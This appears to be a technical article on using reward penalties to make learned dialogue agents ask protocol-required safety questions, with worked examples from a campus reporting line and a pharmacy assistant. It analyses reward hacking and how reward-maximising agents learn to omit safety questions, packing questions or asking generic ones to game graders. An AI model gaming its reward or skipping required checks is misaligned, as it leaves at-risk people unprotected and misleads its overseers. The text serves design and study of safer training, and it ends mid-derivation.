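# Reward penalties that make dialogue agents follow safety protocols

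## Learned dialogue policies and the question that must be asked

A dialogue agent is a program that converses with people for a practical purpose, such as taking a report or collecting a medical history. Its dialogue policy maps the conversation so far to what the agent says or does next, including when it ends the conversation. Programmers can write the policy by hand, or they can train it using records of experts at work, trial and error, or both. Organisations that run such conversations often have a protocol, which is a written requirement about what someone must ask or do, and under what conditions. Many protocols contain a safety question, meaning one whose answer may reveal danger.

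A learned policy is not guaranteed to follow the protocol. If training rewards short and complete conversations, and the safety question makes conversations longer and leaves a few incomplete, the policy will tend to stop asking it. A conversation that ends without a required question is an omission. Designers can try to prevent omissions by adding a penalty term, an amount they subtract from the training reward when a detector finds the question missing. The detector is a program or language model that checks the transcript.

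### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Researchers usually model a conversation as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of choices made one after another. Kwan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Recent Advances and Challenges in Reinforcement Learning Methods*, set out its parts. The state is the information the policy has when it acts. Older systems boiled this down to a list of filled and unfilled slots, while an agent built on a language model can use the transcript itself. The action is the next utterance, or the decision to stop. After each action the person replies, the state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which is simply a number. One whole conversation makes an episode. The best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward over an episode:

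V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here s is the starting state; r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive turns; and γ is a discount factor of at most 1, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. In short conversations one can set γ to 1 and add up the rewards.

*Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues, 2026) describes a psychiatric interviewing agent with eight tools besides ordinary speech. One of them, "terminate", closes the interview, so the agent's choice of when to stop also determines which questions it never asks.

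In an invented example, a university runs a text line where people report safety problems, such as a theft, a man following them, or a fight outside a dormitory. The agent finds out what happened, where, and who was involved, and passes the report to campus officers. The university's protocol requires the agent to ask "Are you safe right now?" before it ends any conversation. But the designers of the training reward thought mainly about good reports and short chats, so the reward adds 10 for a complete report and subtracts 0.5 for each turn the agent takes.

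Suppose that the safety question takes one extra turn and makes 4% of reporters leave before they complete the report. Asking then costs

0.5 + 0.04 × 10 = 0.9

per conversation. (The figure is approximate, because a reporter who leaves early also saves the agent some later turns.) The reward contains nothing on the other side of the ledger, since the answer to the question earns no points. A policy that never asks scores about 0.9 higher than one that always does, and a penalty term has to outweigh that difference.

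The numbers are made up, but both drawbacks have counterparts in real systems. Schmidgall and colleagues penalized their agent for long interviews during training. The penalty was zero below 30 turns, then rose from 0.1 to 1.0 by turn 40. Liu, Mayfield and Huang (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Facts of User-Dispatcher Interactions via Text-based Reporting Systems*, studied 3,363 chats from LiveSafe, an app through which students and staff report incidents to campus dispatchers. In 94 of the chats, a little under 3%, the person never answered the dispatcher's last question. In 49 of these the dispatcher had asked for details such as a location, a description of the attacker or the user's contact information, and in 31 the dispatcher had asked the person to move to another channel, such as a phone call or a meeting with an officer. We can't tell from the logs whether the question drove anyone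 away, but 4% is not an unreasonable guess.

### Three ways to obtain a policy

The most direct way to make an agent ask the safety question is to write rules. If the report has no location, the agent asks for one; if every field is full and the safety question has not yet come up, it asks that question; otherwise it closes the conversation. *Agent-Aware Dropout DQN for Safe and Efficient On-line Dialogue Policy Learning* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes such policies as often reliable within their predefined scope but unable to adapt. A rule for the safety question is easy to write and inspect, but the rest of the conversation is harder to cover with rules because frightened people do not answer in the order the designer expected.

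Imitation learning uses logs of expert conversations to train a model to predict, from the conversation so far, what the expert wrote next. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Emotional Support Delivery in Text-Based Community Safety Reporting*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 in this way on LiveSafe chat logs, so that it could suggest replies to dispatchers and make their emotional support more consistent. The method needs good examples but no reward. Because it judges the model by how closely it matches the experts, common messages dominate the training. *Causal-aware Safe Policy Improvement for Task-oriented dialogue* (2021) gives the example of a pleasantry in a tourist-information conversation. Such a turn occurs in almost every conversation, so it takes the largest share of the learning signal, though it adds little to the outcome. Kwan and colleagues also object that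 supervised learning of this kind ignores the future effects of the current choice. The model also learns to seldom ask any question that the experts seldom asked.

Reinforcement learning scores outcomes and makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. It can use existing logs by giving more weight to turns that led to good outcomes, but logs contain little evidence about questions that experts rarely ask. The agent can also learn from new conversations. Practice on real people is slow and expensive, and an untrained agent treats them badly, so developers usually begin with some imitation learning and then let the agent practise on a user simulator, a model that plays the caller or patient. Older simulators used fixed rules to work through a stack of goals, whereas newer ones are language models given a written character to play. Episode length also matters. Much reinforcement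 learning for language models has scored each reply as if it ended the conversation. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) argues that turn-by-turn supervision cannot teach an agent when to move on from taking a history, and instead trains on complete medical consultations of up to 60 messages.

### Group comparison and the pull towards a reference policy

Both of these medical agents learned through group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training models on mathematics problems. Some earlier methods train a second network to estimate how well a conversation ought to go, and then compare the actual result with the estimate. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of attempts from the same starting point and compares them with each other. Each attempt i receives an advantage

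Aᵢ = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

and training makes the words in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. The comparison needs a fair number of attempts to be informative; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 for each problem.

For example, four simulated conversations on the campus line might begin with the same message and all end in a complete report. Two skip the safety question and finish in five turns, for a reward of 7.5. The other two include it and take six turns, for a reward of 7.0. The average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the conversations without the question get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. In the basic version of the method, every word in a conversation gets the same advantage. The method doesn't identify the safety question as the cause of the lower score, but over thousands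 of such groups, the lower-scoring conversations have that question in common, so the agent asks it less often. If all four conversations had skipped the question and earned 7.5, the agent would have had no difference in reward to learn from.

A policy trained only to maximize reward can drift into odd language that happens to score well. GRPO in its original form therefore penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over the possible next words, and a coefficient sets its strength (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*). As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, GRPO applies this penalty directly in the training loss and leaves the reward unchanged. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025),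 which proposes a variant of GRPO, drops the penalty for simplicity and to save memory. Where the penalty is used, it preserves the reference policy's behavior, good or bad, so if the reference policy rarely asks about safety, the penalty discourages the new policy from asking more often.

### What protocols require

Emergency call centres have some of the most detailed protocols. For *LogiDebrief*, Chen, An and colleagues (2025) worked with the emergency communications department in Nashville, Tennessee, to turn its call-taking manuals into 2,215 requirements. These cover 57 types of call and six life-threatening situations, such as childbirth and a blocked airway. Three checks apply to every call: the address, the caller's name and the phone number. These requirements are unconditional ("always ask"). Most of the others are conditional ("ask if X"). For example, if the call involves a medical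 emergency, the call-taker should check whether the patient is breathing normally. If the scene may be unsafe for police officers, the call-taker should find out about the danger.

The campus line's "always ask" is about the simplest kind of requirement. Conditional requirements are harder to enforce because someone first has to establish the condition. In Nashville, a caller reporting an animal bite should be told to "raise the limb", unless the animal was a snake, in which case the advice is the reverse. The software that Chen and colleagues built to review calls looks for each condition in the transcript and skips the requirement if it does not find it. So if the call-taker never asks which animal it was, the software may not detect that the snake instruction was missing too.

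The Nashville reviews also mark each of the three universal checks "Yes", "No" or "Refused", so a caller who declines to give an address does not count against the call-taker. The coverage rate is likewise the share of conversations requiring a safety question in which the agent asks it, so a conversation still counts as covered if the reporter ignores "Are you safe right now?" A Nashville call-taker should ask for the address in the opening turns and confirm it again before hanging up, but the campus agent may ask its safety question at any point before the conversation ends.

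Campus dispatchers ask similar questions with less of a script. In one LiveSafe chat, a student reported that a man had kept grabbing a friend's shoulder, and the dispatcher replied, "was your friend injured? Does she need medical attention?" The dispatcher seems to have relied on their own good sense. Liu and colleagues (2022) remark that many safety organisations do not yet have clear, standardised protocols.

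In psychiatric intake, the first structured interview with a new patient, the obvious safety questions concern thoughts of suicide and access to the means. For a pharmacist, they concern the customer's current medicines and allergies. A simulated consultation from Liévin and colleagues shows why the exact question matters. A 33-year-old woman reports swollen lips. The simulator may mention only "a blood pressure pill" unless the agent asks for its name or class, so a general "anything else I should know?" would not reveal the name. The agent asks the specific question, learns that she began taking lisinopril two weeks earlier, and correctly identifies the drug as the cause of a swelling that needs emergency care.

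### Errors of commission and omission

An agent makes an error of commission when it writes something harmful, such as a recommendation for a drug the patient must not take, and an error of omission when it leaves out something it should have written. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark of medical advice from language models, uses the same distinction and reports that omissions made up most of the severe errors across the models it covers. The benchmark also includes an imaginary adviser that recommends nothing, which therefore never makes an error of commission but had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases.

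A safety score that counts only harmful content can therefore favour a model that doesn't answer. In *IatroBench*, Gringras (2026) graded replies to difficult medical requests on two scales, 0 to 3 for harmful content and 0 to 4 for harmful omissions. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 averaged 0.09 for content and 1.13 for omissions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus averaged 0.16 and 0.79. GPT-5.2 looks safer if only harmful content is counted. Part of its omission score comes from empty replies, which contain no harmful content but don't help the person asking.

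*IatroBench* deals with advice missing from a single reply. When an agent omits a question, it also loses the answer and any action it would have based on that answer. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026) notes that, in interviews generally, the questions an interviewer selects determine what the patient reveals.

This is why the usual safeguard, a filter that examines what the agent has written, does not help. Schmidgall and colleagues observe that a filter can stop an unsafe prescription because the prescription is in the output, but has nothing to act on when the agent never asks a question. On the campus line, "Where did this happen?" and "Thank you, officers have your report" are both harmless, so both pass. A reporter hiding in a locked bathroom may even leave the same transcript as one sitting safely at home, if neither brings it up and the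 agent does not ask. To detect the omission, a checker needs the protocol, information about whether the requirement applied, and confirmation that the conversation is over, since the agent may still ask the question before then.

Even a checker that looks for omissions can miss them if its instructions are poor. In *IatroBench*, a detailed evaluation found some omission harm in 551 replies. A second language model, using a simpler rubric, scored 477 of those as having none. Two physicians who applied the simpler rubric agreed with that model about as well as they agreed with each other, or better, and Gringras blames the rubric.

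## Why a policy trained on experts repeats their omissions

Experts often leave out safety questions that their protocols require. An organisation training a dialogue agent usually starts from its own logs and assumes that its experts did the job properly. The agent then tends to repeat their omissions, whether it copies their messages or learns from a reward that designers inferred from the experts' behaviour.

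### How often people leave the question out

The best figures come from telephone crisis lines, where the safety question is whether the caller is thinking about suicide. Brian Mishara and colleagues listened silently to 2,611 calls to 14 centres in a US network and rated what the helpers did against models of good practice. Their paper, *Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (2007), reports that the centres varied greatly and that helpers did not systematically assess suicide risk.

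*Established Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2016) covers 1,431 callers. Helpers did not ask 723 of them, just over half, about suicidal thoughts. The subject came up in 474 calls, but in 46% of those the helper did not ask about the means. In 159 calls the helper knew that the caller was considering suicide and had chosen a method, but in only 30 of those did the helper ask whether an attempt was already under way.

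These were omissions because the helpers were breaking both the accreditation guidelines and their own directors' procedures. The findings prompted the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a network of more than 120 centres, to write risk assessment standards, which it phased in during 2007. The figures therefore describe practice about twenty years ago, before those standards. Joiner and colleagues add that earlier research found similar gaps among mental health professionals and primary care doctors.

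A second study from the same period gives some idea of what helpers missed. About three weeks after the original call, researchers phoned back 801 callers whom crisis centres had classed as non-suicidal. Of these, 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of the 52 said they had told the helper. The centres had not carried out a risk assessment with any of them. *An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 1* reports a share of nearly 12%, but that figure also includes people whose suicidal thoughts came after the call.

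More recent numbers are harder to compare. In *The impact of their role on telephone crisis support workers' psychological wellbeing*, crisis-line workers reported specifically discussing suicide with callers in 56.5% of calls, although it was the main subject of only 3.8%. Some of those callers must have raised it themselves, so the workers presumably asked about it less often than they discussed it.

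Emergency call centres seem to do better. Chen and colleagues say errors are rare in Nashville because professional operators handle the calls. They don't publish an omission rate, and the centre would have trouble producing one by hand because its reviewers check 3.32% of calls and spend an average of 11.5 minutes on each.

Their software, LogiDebrief, writes each requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things happen. One operator means "at some point in this stretch of the call", so it can express "the call-taker asks for the address in the opening turns". Another means "at every point", and the two together can express "whenever the caller gives an address, the call-taker checks it soon afterwards". LogiDebrief uses a language model only for small questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for an address, and combines the answers using the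 logic. With GPT-4o as the language model, it got every entry right on 94% of the review forms for real calls. GPT-4o on its own, with the manuals and some worked examples in its prompt, did so on 59%.

The real calls contained too few mistakes for a thorough test, so Chen and colleagues also simulated 13,200 calls with scripted call-takers who knew only 25%, 50% or 75% of the requirements. Before training an agent, an organisation could run a similar check on its logs to find out what coverage rate the agent is likely to inherit.

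The campus logs do not allow that calculation yet. In their 2022 study of LiveSafe, Liu and colleagues found clear differences in how quickly dispatchers replied across 111 organisations, and in how they gave emotional support at the three organisations studied more closely. They also labelled the dispatchers' questions in 69 chats. Dispatchers asked nothing about the event in 17 of these chats and asked 103 questions in the other 52, most often about the attacker and the location. The labels cover the attacker, target, location, weapon, times and stolen property, but not the reporter's present safety, so they do not show how often dispatchers asked about it.

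In a 2024 follow-up covering 8,239 incidents at 130 institutions, Liu and colleagues found that dispatchers gave less emotional support the longer their organisation had used the system. Their regression implies that the odds of support fell by about 12% with each year of use. At many organisations, emotional support and safety questions both depend on the dispatcher's own initiative, so safety questions may plausibly have faded in the same way.

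### Good and bad reasons for not asking

Some of these omissions were probably sensible. The reporter may already have answered the question. In one LiveSafe chat, a student reported men who were catcalling and surrounding women, then said they had run back to another building and thought the men had left. Asking "Are you safe right now?" would have added little. The question may also not fit the reporter. In 24 of the 69 labelled incidents, the reporter was not the victim, and a dispatcher might reasonably ask about the victim instead.

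It may also be the wrong moment to ask questions. When a student with chills and trouble breathing wrote to LiveSafe, the dispatcher asked for a name, a location and a room number and sent an officer before asking about diabetes and an inhaler. Starting with the medical questions would have delayed the officer. The 2022 study cites earlier research in which emergency callers saw a series of questions as a way of delaying help and became angry. Crisis helpers face a similar problem because many callers choose the telephone to stay in control of the conversation.

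Other reasons are worse. Heinz, Mergl and colleagues (2019), in *Depression stigma and management of suicidal callers*, surveyed 893 counsellors on the main German crisis line about when they ask concrete questions about suicide. Only one said in every call. Another 36.3% ask if they become suspicious, 37.6% ask as the signs become clearer during the conversation, and 25.6% ask only if the caller mentions suicide first. The German service doesn't require a standard risk assessment, so these counsellors were not breaking a protocol. But their answers varied with how much they thought they knew. Among those who felt very well informed about suicidality, 15.9% wait for the caller to raise it, compared with 33.3% of those who felt less well informed. Counsellors' attitudes towards depression made a difference too. (Only about one in ten of the line's counsellors took part, and they were describing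 their own habits.)

Waiting for callers to bring up suicidal thoughts is risky. *Patterns of Signs That Telephone Crisis Support Workers Associate with Suicide Risk* notes some evidence that suicidal thinking impairs people's ability to identify and describe their emotions. If so, the callers in most danger may be among the least likely to mention these thoughts.

### What imitation copies

Imitation learning has no way to separate good reasons from bad ones except through the transcript. Take all the moments in the logs that look the same to the model, and suppose that experts ask the safety question in a fraction p of them. If the model gives the question probability q, its average training loss at those moments is

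L(q) = −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

which is smallest when q = p. If dispatchers ask 30% of the time, a well-trained model gives the question a probability of 30%.

The model can learn when experts skip a question if the transcript shows the reason. For example, it can learn that dispatchers seldom ask about safety after the reporter has mentioned being at home. But a dispatcher may also skip the question because of a busy shift, poor training or discomfort with the subject, none of which appears in the text. The training data then contains similar conversations with and without the question, and the model learns to ask it at the average rate.

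The agent can end up asking even less often than the experts. Suppose dispatchers on the campus line ask the safety question in 80% of chats, but at no fixed point. At each of five turns, if they have not asked yet, they have a 27.5% chance of asking (1 − 0.725⁵ ≈ 0.80). If the agent picks its messages at random according to the learned probabilities, it will also ask in about 80% of chats. But many systems choose the most likely message each time. Such an agent never asks the safety question if some other message is more likely at all five turns.

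In practice, a policy copies its experts only approximately. Liu and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 on 31,359 dispatcher messages. It offered emotional support in 4.48% of its replies, compared with 2.96% for the human dispatchers, but it offered less than they did in mental health cases.

In one of their published examples, a man reports that a stranger stormed into a library room and grabbed his wife's hand. The human dispatcher asked how long ago it happened. The fine-tuned Llama 2 model expressed sympathy and asked about the place and the time. Neither asked whether the wife was safe. GPT-3.5, which was not trained on the dispatchers' logs, wrote that it wanted to make sure she was safe right now. This is a single case, and GPT-3.5 is a different model from Llama 2, so we can't conclude that the fine-tuning removed a question Llama 2 would otherwise have asked. Seventeen students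 compared the two models' replies and scored the fine-tuned model higher for emotional support. A reward built on ratings like these would not have penalized the model for leaving out the safety question.

### A reward read from the rest of the conversation

Reinforcement learning does not have to copy the experts' messages, but it needs a reward, and designers may take that from the experts too. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025) do this in *Grounded in Reality* with a method they call Learn-to-Ask. They used 2,000 real conversations between pharmacists and people who wanted over-the-counter medicine, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. The conversations typically last three to five turns. Much of the method's appeal is that it needs no user simulator, since a simulator that answers like a real patient is hard to build.

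The method cuts each conversation at every turn, and the agent sees only the part before the cut. A language model reads both parts and lists the important new facts that the customer gave the pharmacist after the cut. This list becomes the target set for that turn. In the example prompt, a customer has a cold and a bad cough. Later in the conversation, the customer says they have no fever and are coughing up yellow phlegm, so the target set has three items: fever, type of cough, and colour of phlegm.

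The same list determines when to stop. The correct decision is to continue if the target set contains anything, and to stop if it is empty or the pharmacist's conversation is over.

This has an advantage over imitation. Two pharmacists may ask about fever and cough in different orders, and a model that learns to predict the next message treats one order as right. Here the agent gets credit for asking about any item that the pharmacist eventually covered, but none for an item that the pharmacist never covered, however important.

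At each turn the agent produces either a question or a stop marker, and receives the reward

R = R_s(1 + βR_a) + Ω

R_s is 1 if the agent's decision to continue or stop is correct under the rule above, and 0 otherwise. R_a is the question's grade from a second language-model prompt: 1 if the question is directly about something in the target set, 0.5 if it is relevant but less precise, and 0 if it is irrelevant. The constant β sets how much the grade matters.

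Ω regulates the output, and in the experiments it scores only the format. A message with exactly one question gets 1, and a message with two gets 0.5. A correct stop gets 1 if the output contains only the stop marker. Ω is 0 whenever R_s is 0. Wei and colleagues limited the number of questions because a model could otherwise put many into one message to raise the chance that one of them is in the target set.

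Because R_s multiplies the grade, even a good question gets no reward if the agent asks it after the point where the pharmacist stopped asking. Wei and colleagues wanted to discourage questions once the agent has enough information, since they wear people out, but the pharmacist may have stopped before that point.

### What the safety question earns

Suppose a pharmacist recommends a medicine without ever asking about allergies. The table below shows the agent's reward for that conversation. The numbers come from the formula of Wei and colleagues, with β = 2, though they do not publish this calculation.

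| What the pharmacist did at this turn | What the agent does | R_s | R_a | Ω | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went on asking | Asks about an item in the target set | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Went on asking | Asks about allergies | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Went on asking | Stops | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopped | Stops | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Stopped | Asks about allergies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

While the pharmacist is still asking questions, the allergy question earns 2, or 3 if the grader considers it relevant, but a question from the target set earns 4. Once the pharmacist has stopped, the allergy question earns nothing and stopping earns 2. Asking about allergies is therefore never the best choice. Wei and colleagues mainly trained with GRPO, using five attempts per context, so the allergy question becomes rarer whenever it scores below its group's average. The method also scores each turn separately, so the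 agent cannot make up the lost reward later in the conversation.

A designer could subtract a penalty P from the reward when the agent stops without asking about allergies. At the point where the pharmacist stops, stopping would then earn 2 − P and asking would still earn 0. Asking becomes the better choice only if P is larger than 2.

The true threshold may be 4, judging by a check of the formula against the average total rewards in the test results. The smaller trained model, with 7 billion parameters, averages 3.27. Correct decisions and format account for about 1.85 of that, which leaves 1.42 for the questions. If correct stops get a question grade of 0, 1.42 is too much for β = 2, and a larger β that fits the trained model does not fit the untrained one. If every correct stop gets a question grade of 1, β = 2 fits both models almost exactly, and a correct stop would be worth 1 + 2 +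 1 = 4. Anyone adding a penalty to this method should take its size from the released code, not from the formula alone.

### Why the targets leave out standard questions

The example assumed that the pharmacist skipped the allergy question. Even if pharmacists do ask it, the policy may not learn to ask it, because Wei and colleagues recommend removing generic information from the target sets, which could include this question.

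Their example is pregnancy. Health professionals commonly ask about it before they choose a medicine, so it would appear in the target sets of many conversations. An agent could then get a full grade by asking about pregnancy early on, whatever the customer's complaint. Wei and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the agent earns reward without doing what the designers wanted. They suggest taking a few hundred conversations, counting how often each item appears, and removing any that passes a threshold such as 80%. Alternatively, a person can read a sample and pick out the generic items. Wei and colleagues say that allergies, medicines already taken, past illnesses and pregnancy are easy to find this way.

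This is reasonable for their purpose, because they wanted an agent that follows up on the particular complaint, and a question that fits every customer doesn't help it learn to do that. But the list is mostly safety questions, which are common because they are standard procedure. If a protocol requires always asking about allergies, perfect compliance puts that question in every conversation, and the filter removes it.

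With a threshold of 80%, a question that experts ask in 60% of conversations stays in the targets and earns credit in those conversations. Perversely, if the organisation retrains its staff and they begin to ask it in 90% of conversations, the question disappears from the targets and earns no credit.

The filter can also change the stopping decision. For example, a pharmacist might ask about fever and cough, then about allergies, and then recommend something. Without the filter, the target set after the cough question still contains allergies, so the correct decision is to continue. With the filter, the set is empty, so the correct decision under the published rule is to stop. The agent then earns its reward for ending the conversation just before the allergy question, and learns to skip a question that the protocol requires and the pharmacist asked.

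Keeping the item is also a problem, because the agent may then ask about pregnancy where it makes no sense. How often a question is asked doesn't, by itself, show whether it is common because it is an easy guess or because somebody decided it must always come up.

### What the results measure

The method works well by the standard of what Wei and colleagues set out to do. They trained two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter version asked a question that squarely hit the target set 13% of the time and stopped at 16% of the turns where it should have. Training raised these figures to 41% and 93%. For the 32-billion-parameter version, question accuracy rose from 13% to 37% and correct stopping from 52% to 88%. Another training algorithm, CISPO, did somewhat better than GRPO, reaching 47% and 94% on the smaller model.

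Plain imitation did much worse. It raised the smaller model's rate of correct stopping to 74% but cut the share of its questions that hit the target to 8%, lower than the untrained model's. Both parts of the reward mattered. When Wei and colleagues removed the reward for the stopping decision, the smaller model stopped correctly only 2% of the time.

However, these tests use the same kind of target sets as the training. They count an agent as stopping correctly if it ends a conversation without asking about allergies, as the pharmacist did, and as making a mistake if it asks about them at that point. The 93% is a rate of agreement with the pharmacists, including agreement with their omissions, so a better score doesn't show whether the agent covers a question they skipped.

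Wei and colleagues also deployed a model in their Medication AI Assistant, which asks people about their symptoms, recommends over-the-counter medicines and has thousands of users a day. They trained the larger model for this assistant on a dataset more than 100 times the size of the first, covering ten times as many conditions. In a four-week trial alongside the previous production model, it scored 93% for completeness of information and 88% for good questions.

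The comparison with human experts is based on sales. Conversations with the new model led to a purchase 1.87 times as often as conversations in a parallel service with human staff. The human figure comes from historical data, so the customers, products and season may have differed. *Grounded in Reality* describes the model's performance as "even superior to human experts" in its abstract but as comparable in its conclusion. Purchases are also a poor measure for safety questions, because a question about allergies makes the conversation longer and the answer is sometimes a reason not to sell the product. Omitting the question could well raise the purchase rate.

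### Putting a requirement back in

The live system does give an organisation some ways to intervene. The prompts that extract the targets and grade the questions each have an anchor set, a small collection of hand-checked examples. An automatic search tries different wordings of a prompt and keeps the one whose output agrees best with the anchor set. Staff regularly pick out conversations that the system handled badly or that were hard to judge. Experts review them, and the results go into the anchor sets before the next round of training. Wei and colleagues mention that staff could add new safety guidelines to the grader in this way.

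Under the published formula, changing the grader would help only while the pharmacist is still asking questions. A grader that scores the allergy question highly can then raise the question's reward from 2 to 4, the same as the other good questions. After the pharmacist has stopped asking, R_s is 0, so the question gets no reward even with a perfect grade.

Changing the targets would do more. The original prompt extracts facts from the customer's replies, and customers seldom mention allergies unless asked. An organisation would have to tell the extractor to also list required questions that are still missing. If it added allergies to the target set at the turn where the pharmacist stopped, the correct decision there would become "continue". Asking about allergies would then earn 4 and stopping would earn 0, so nobody would have to choose the size of a penalty. The organisation would need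 to add allergies at that turn only. If they were in the target set at every turn, the agent could get a full grade by asking about them at any point, which is the problem that led Wei and colleagues to filter out generic items. They do not report trying any of this.

They acknowledge that their model inherits the habits of the human experts, including a preference for short conversations. As future work, they propose a penalty that subtracts reward from any conversation that ends without a critical safety question, "even if the human expert omitted it". Their example is a question about allergies, which are also on their list of generic items to keep out of the targets. The penalty would fit naturally into Ω, but they have not tested it there.

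## How a penalty changes what the agent does

The penalty that Wei and colleagues propose is easy to write down. Let r be the reward a conversation would otherwise earn. The new reward is

r′ = r − λ if the conversation ends without the safety question

r′ = r otherwise

where λ (lambda) is a positive number that the designer chooses. The penalty comes at the end because the agent can still ask until then. As with the coverage rate, only the asking counts, not the answer.

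On the campus line, asking the safety question costs about 0.9 per conversation (0.5 for the extra turn and 0.4 for lost reports). Suppose that conversations without the question earn U on average before any penalty. Then a policy that always asks earns U − 0.9 and a policy that never asks earns U − λ, so asking is better when

U − 0.9 > U − λ, which means λ > 0.9

U cancels out, so the designer needs to know how much asking the question reduces the reward, but not the value of a conversation. With λ = 0.5, the policy with the highest reward still never asks the question and incurs the penalty every time.

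The definition also covers conversations in which the reporter leaves before the agent asks the question. A designer could exempt these, but penalizing them gives the agent a reason to ask early, since every turn of delay adds some risk that the reporter leaves and the penalty applies.

### A detector that makes mistakes

During training, a detector decides whether the agent asked. Suppose it misses 20% of omissions and wrongly reports 10% of asked questions as omitted. An omission then costs 0.8λ on average. Asking costs 0.1λ in undeserved penalties, on top of the original 0.9. The penalty separates the two by only 0.7λ, so the condition becomes

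0.7λ > 0.9, or λ > 0.9/0.7 ≈ 1.29

In general, if the question costs c, the detector misses a share m of omissions, and it raises a false alarm on a share f of asked questions, the threshold is

λ > c / (1 − m − f)

Both kinds of mistake raise the threshold equally. A detector with m = 0.5 and f = 0.3 would raise it to 4.5. If m and f add up to 1, the agent pays the same average penalty whether it asks or not, so no value of λ makes asking more attractive. If they add up to more than 1, a larger λ makes asking less attractive.

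This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random. If the detector misses one kind of omission, the agent may learn to produce that kind, which is one of the ways a penalty can be mis-specified.

### Why strict reward shaping cannot create the preference

People often call any added reward term "reward shaping". In the strict sense, the phrase covers only terms that leave the best policy unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which terms these are. The designer chooses a potential function Φ, which gives each state a number, such as a higher number for states that look promising. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

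F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent collects the potential when it enters a promising state and pays it back when it leaves. Without the repayment, things can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the theorem, describes a simulated bicycle rider that learned to ride in circles because doing so kept earning the shaping bonus.

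Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of added term may change the best policy in some decision process. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) specifies that this converse applies to terms that depend only on transitions, when the designer assumes nothing further about the process or its rewards.

We can try this on the campus line with γ = 1 and a potential of 2 for every state in which the agent has already asked about safety. All other states, including the end of the conversation, get a potential of 0.

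| What the agent does | Φ before | Φ after | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks where it happened | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks "Are you safe right now?" | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Asks who was involved | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Closes the conversation | 2 | 0 | −2 |

The total is 0. In a conversation without the safety question every entry is 0, so the total is again 0 and asking remains 0.9 worse. Changing the 2 to 200 makes no difference. The same thing happens for any potential and any number of turns T, because the intermediate terms cancel in the sum:

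Σ γᵗ[γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

With a potential of zero at the end, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the conversation started and on nothing the agent did.

The potential Φ must be zero at the end of an episode. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping normally subtracts each potential at the next transition, but the last state has no next transition. Any potential left there stays in the total reward and can change which policy is best. Grzes (2017) treats this case in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, and *A Unified Framework* cites that work for the rule that Φ should end at zero.

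If a designer breaks the rule and leaves a potential of 2 on conversations that end with the question asked, the −2 in the last row disappears and these conversations earn 2 more than the others. The agent then has the same incentive as under a penalty of λ = 2. A penalty for omissions therefore works by changing the objective, which strict shaping forbids. The campus line needs this change because its original objective favours skipping the question.

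A potential-based bonus can still speed up learning in methods that use the reward at each turn. It has no effect in basic GRPO, which compares total rewards, because the bonus cancels out of those totals.

### Preferring to ask and always asking

The threshold of 0.9 is an average over reporters. If a reporter has a probability d of leaving because of the question, asking it lowers the expected reward, before any penalty, by 0.5 + 10d, since a complete report is worth 10. With λ = 1.5 and a perfect detector, asking gives the higher total reward only when d is below 10%. Somebody typing in short bursts from a hiding place might have a 30% chance of breaking off, so asking would lower the expected reward by 3.5. If the transcript gives any sign of this, the policy that earns the most reward asks most reporters but skips this one, who may need the question most.

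To make asking the better choice in every conversation, λ has to exceed the largest loss of reward from asking, not the average loss. The largest loss here is at most 10.5, for a reporter who is certain to leave. With the imperfect detector, λ has to exceed 15. A penalty that large treats omitting the question as worse than losing a report, and the organisation should decide whether it agrees. The protocol uses the word "always", but whoever wrote it may not have considered reporters who leave.

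A trained agent may not always ask, even when asking is the better choice in every situation, because it chooses its words with some randomness and many training methods also keep it close to the reference policy.

### The pull of the reference policy

Suppose training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy π_ref. For a single choice among outputs y, the objective is

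Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

subject to the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier κ for the constraint, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − β(log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + κ = 0

Solving for the logarithm gives

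log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant

and therefore

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

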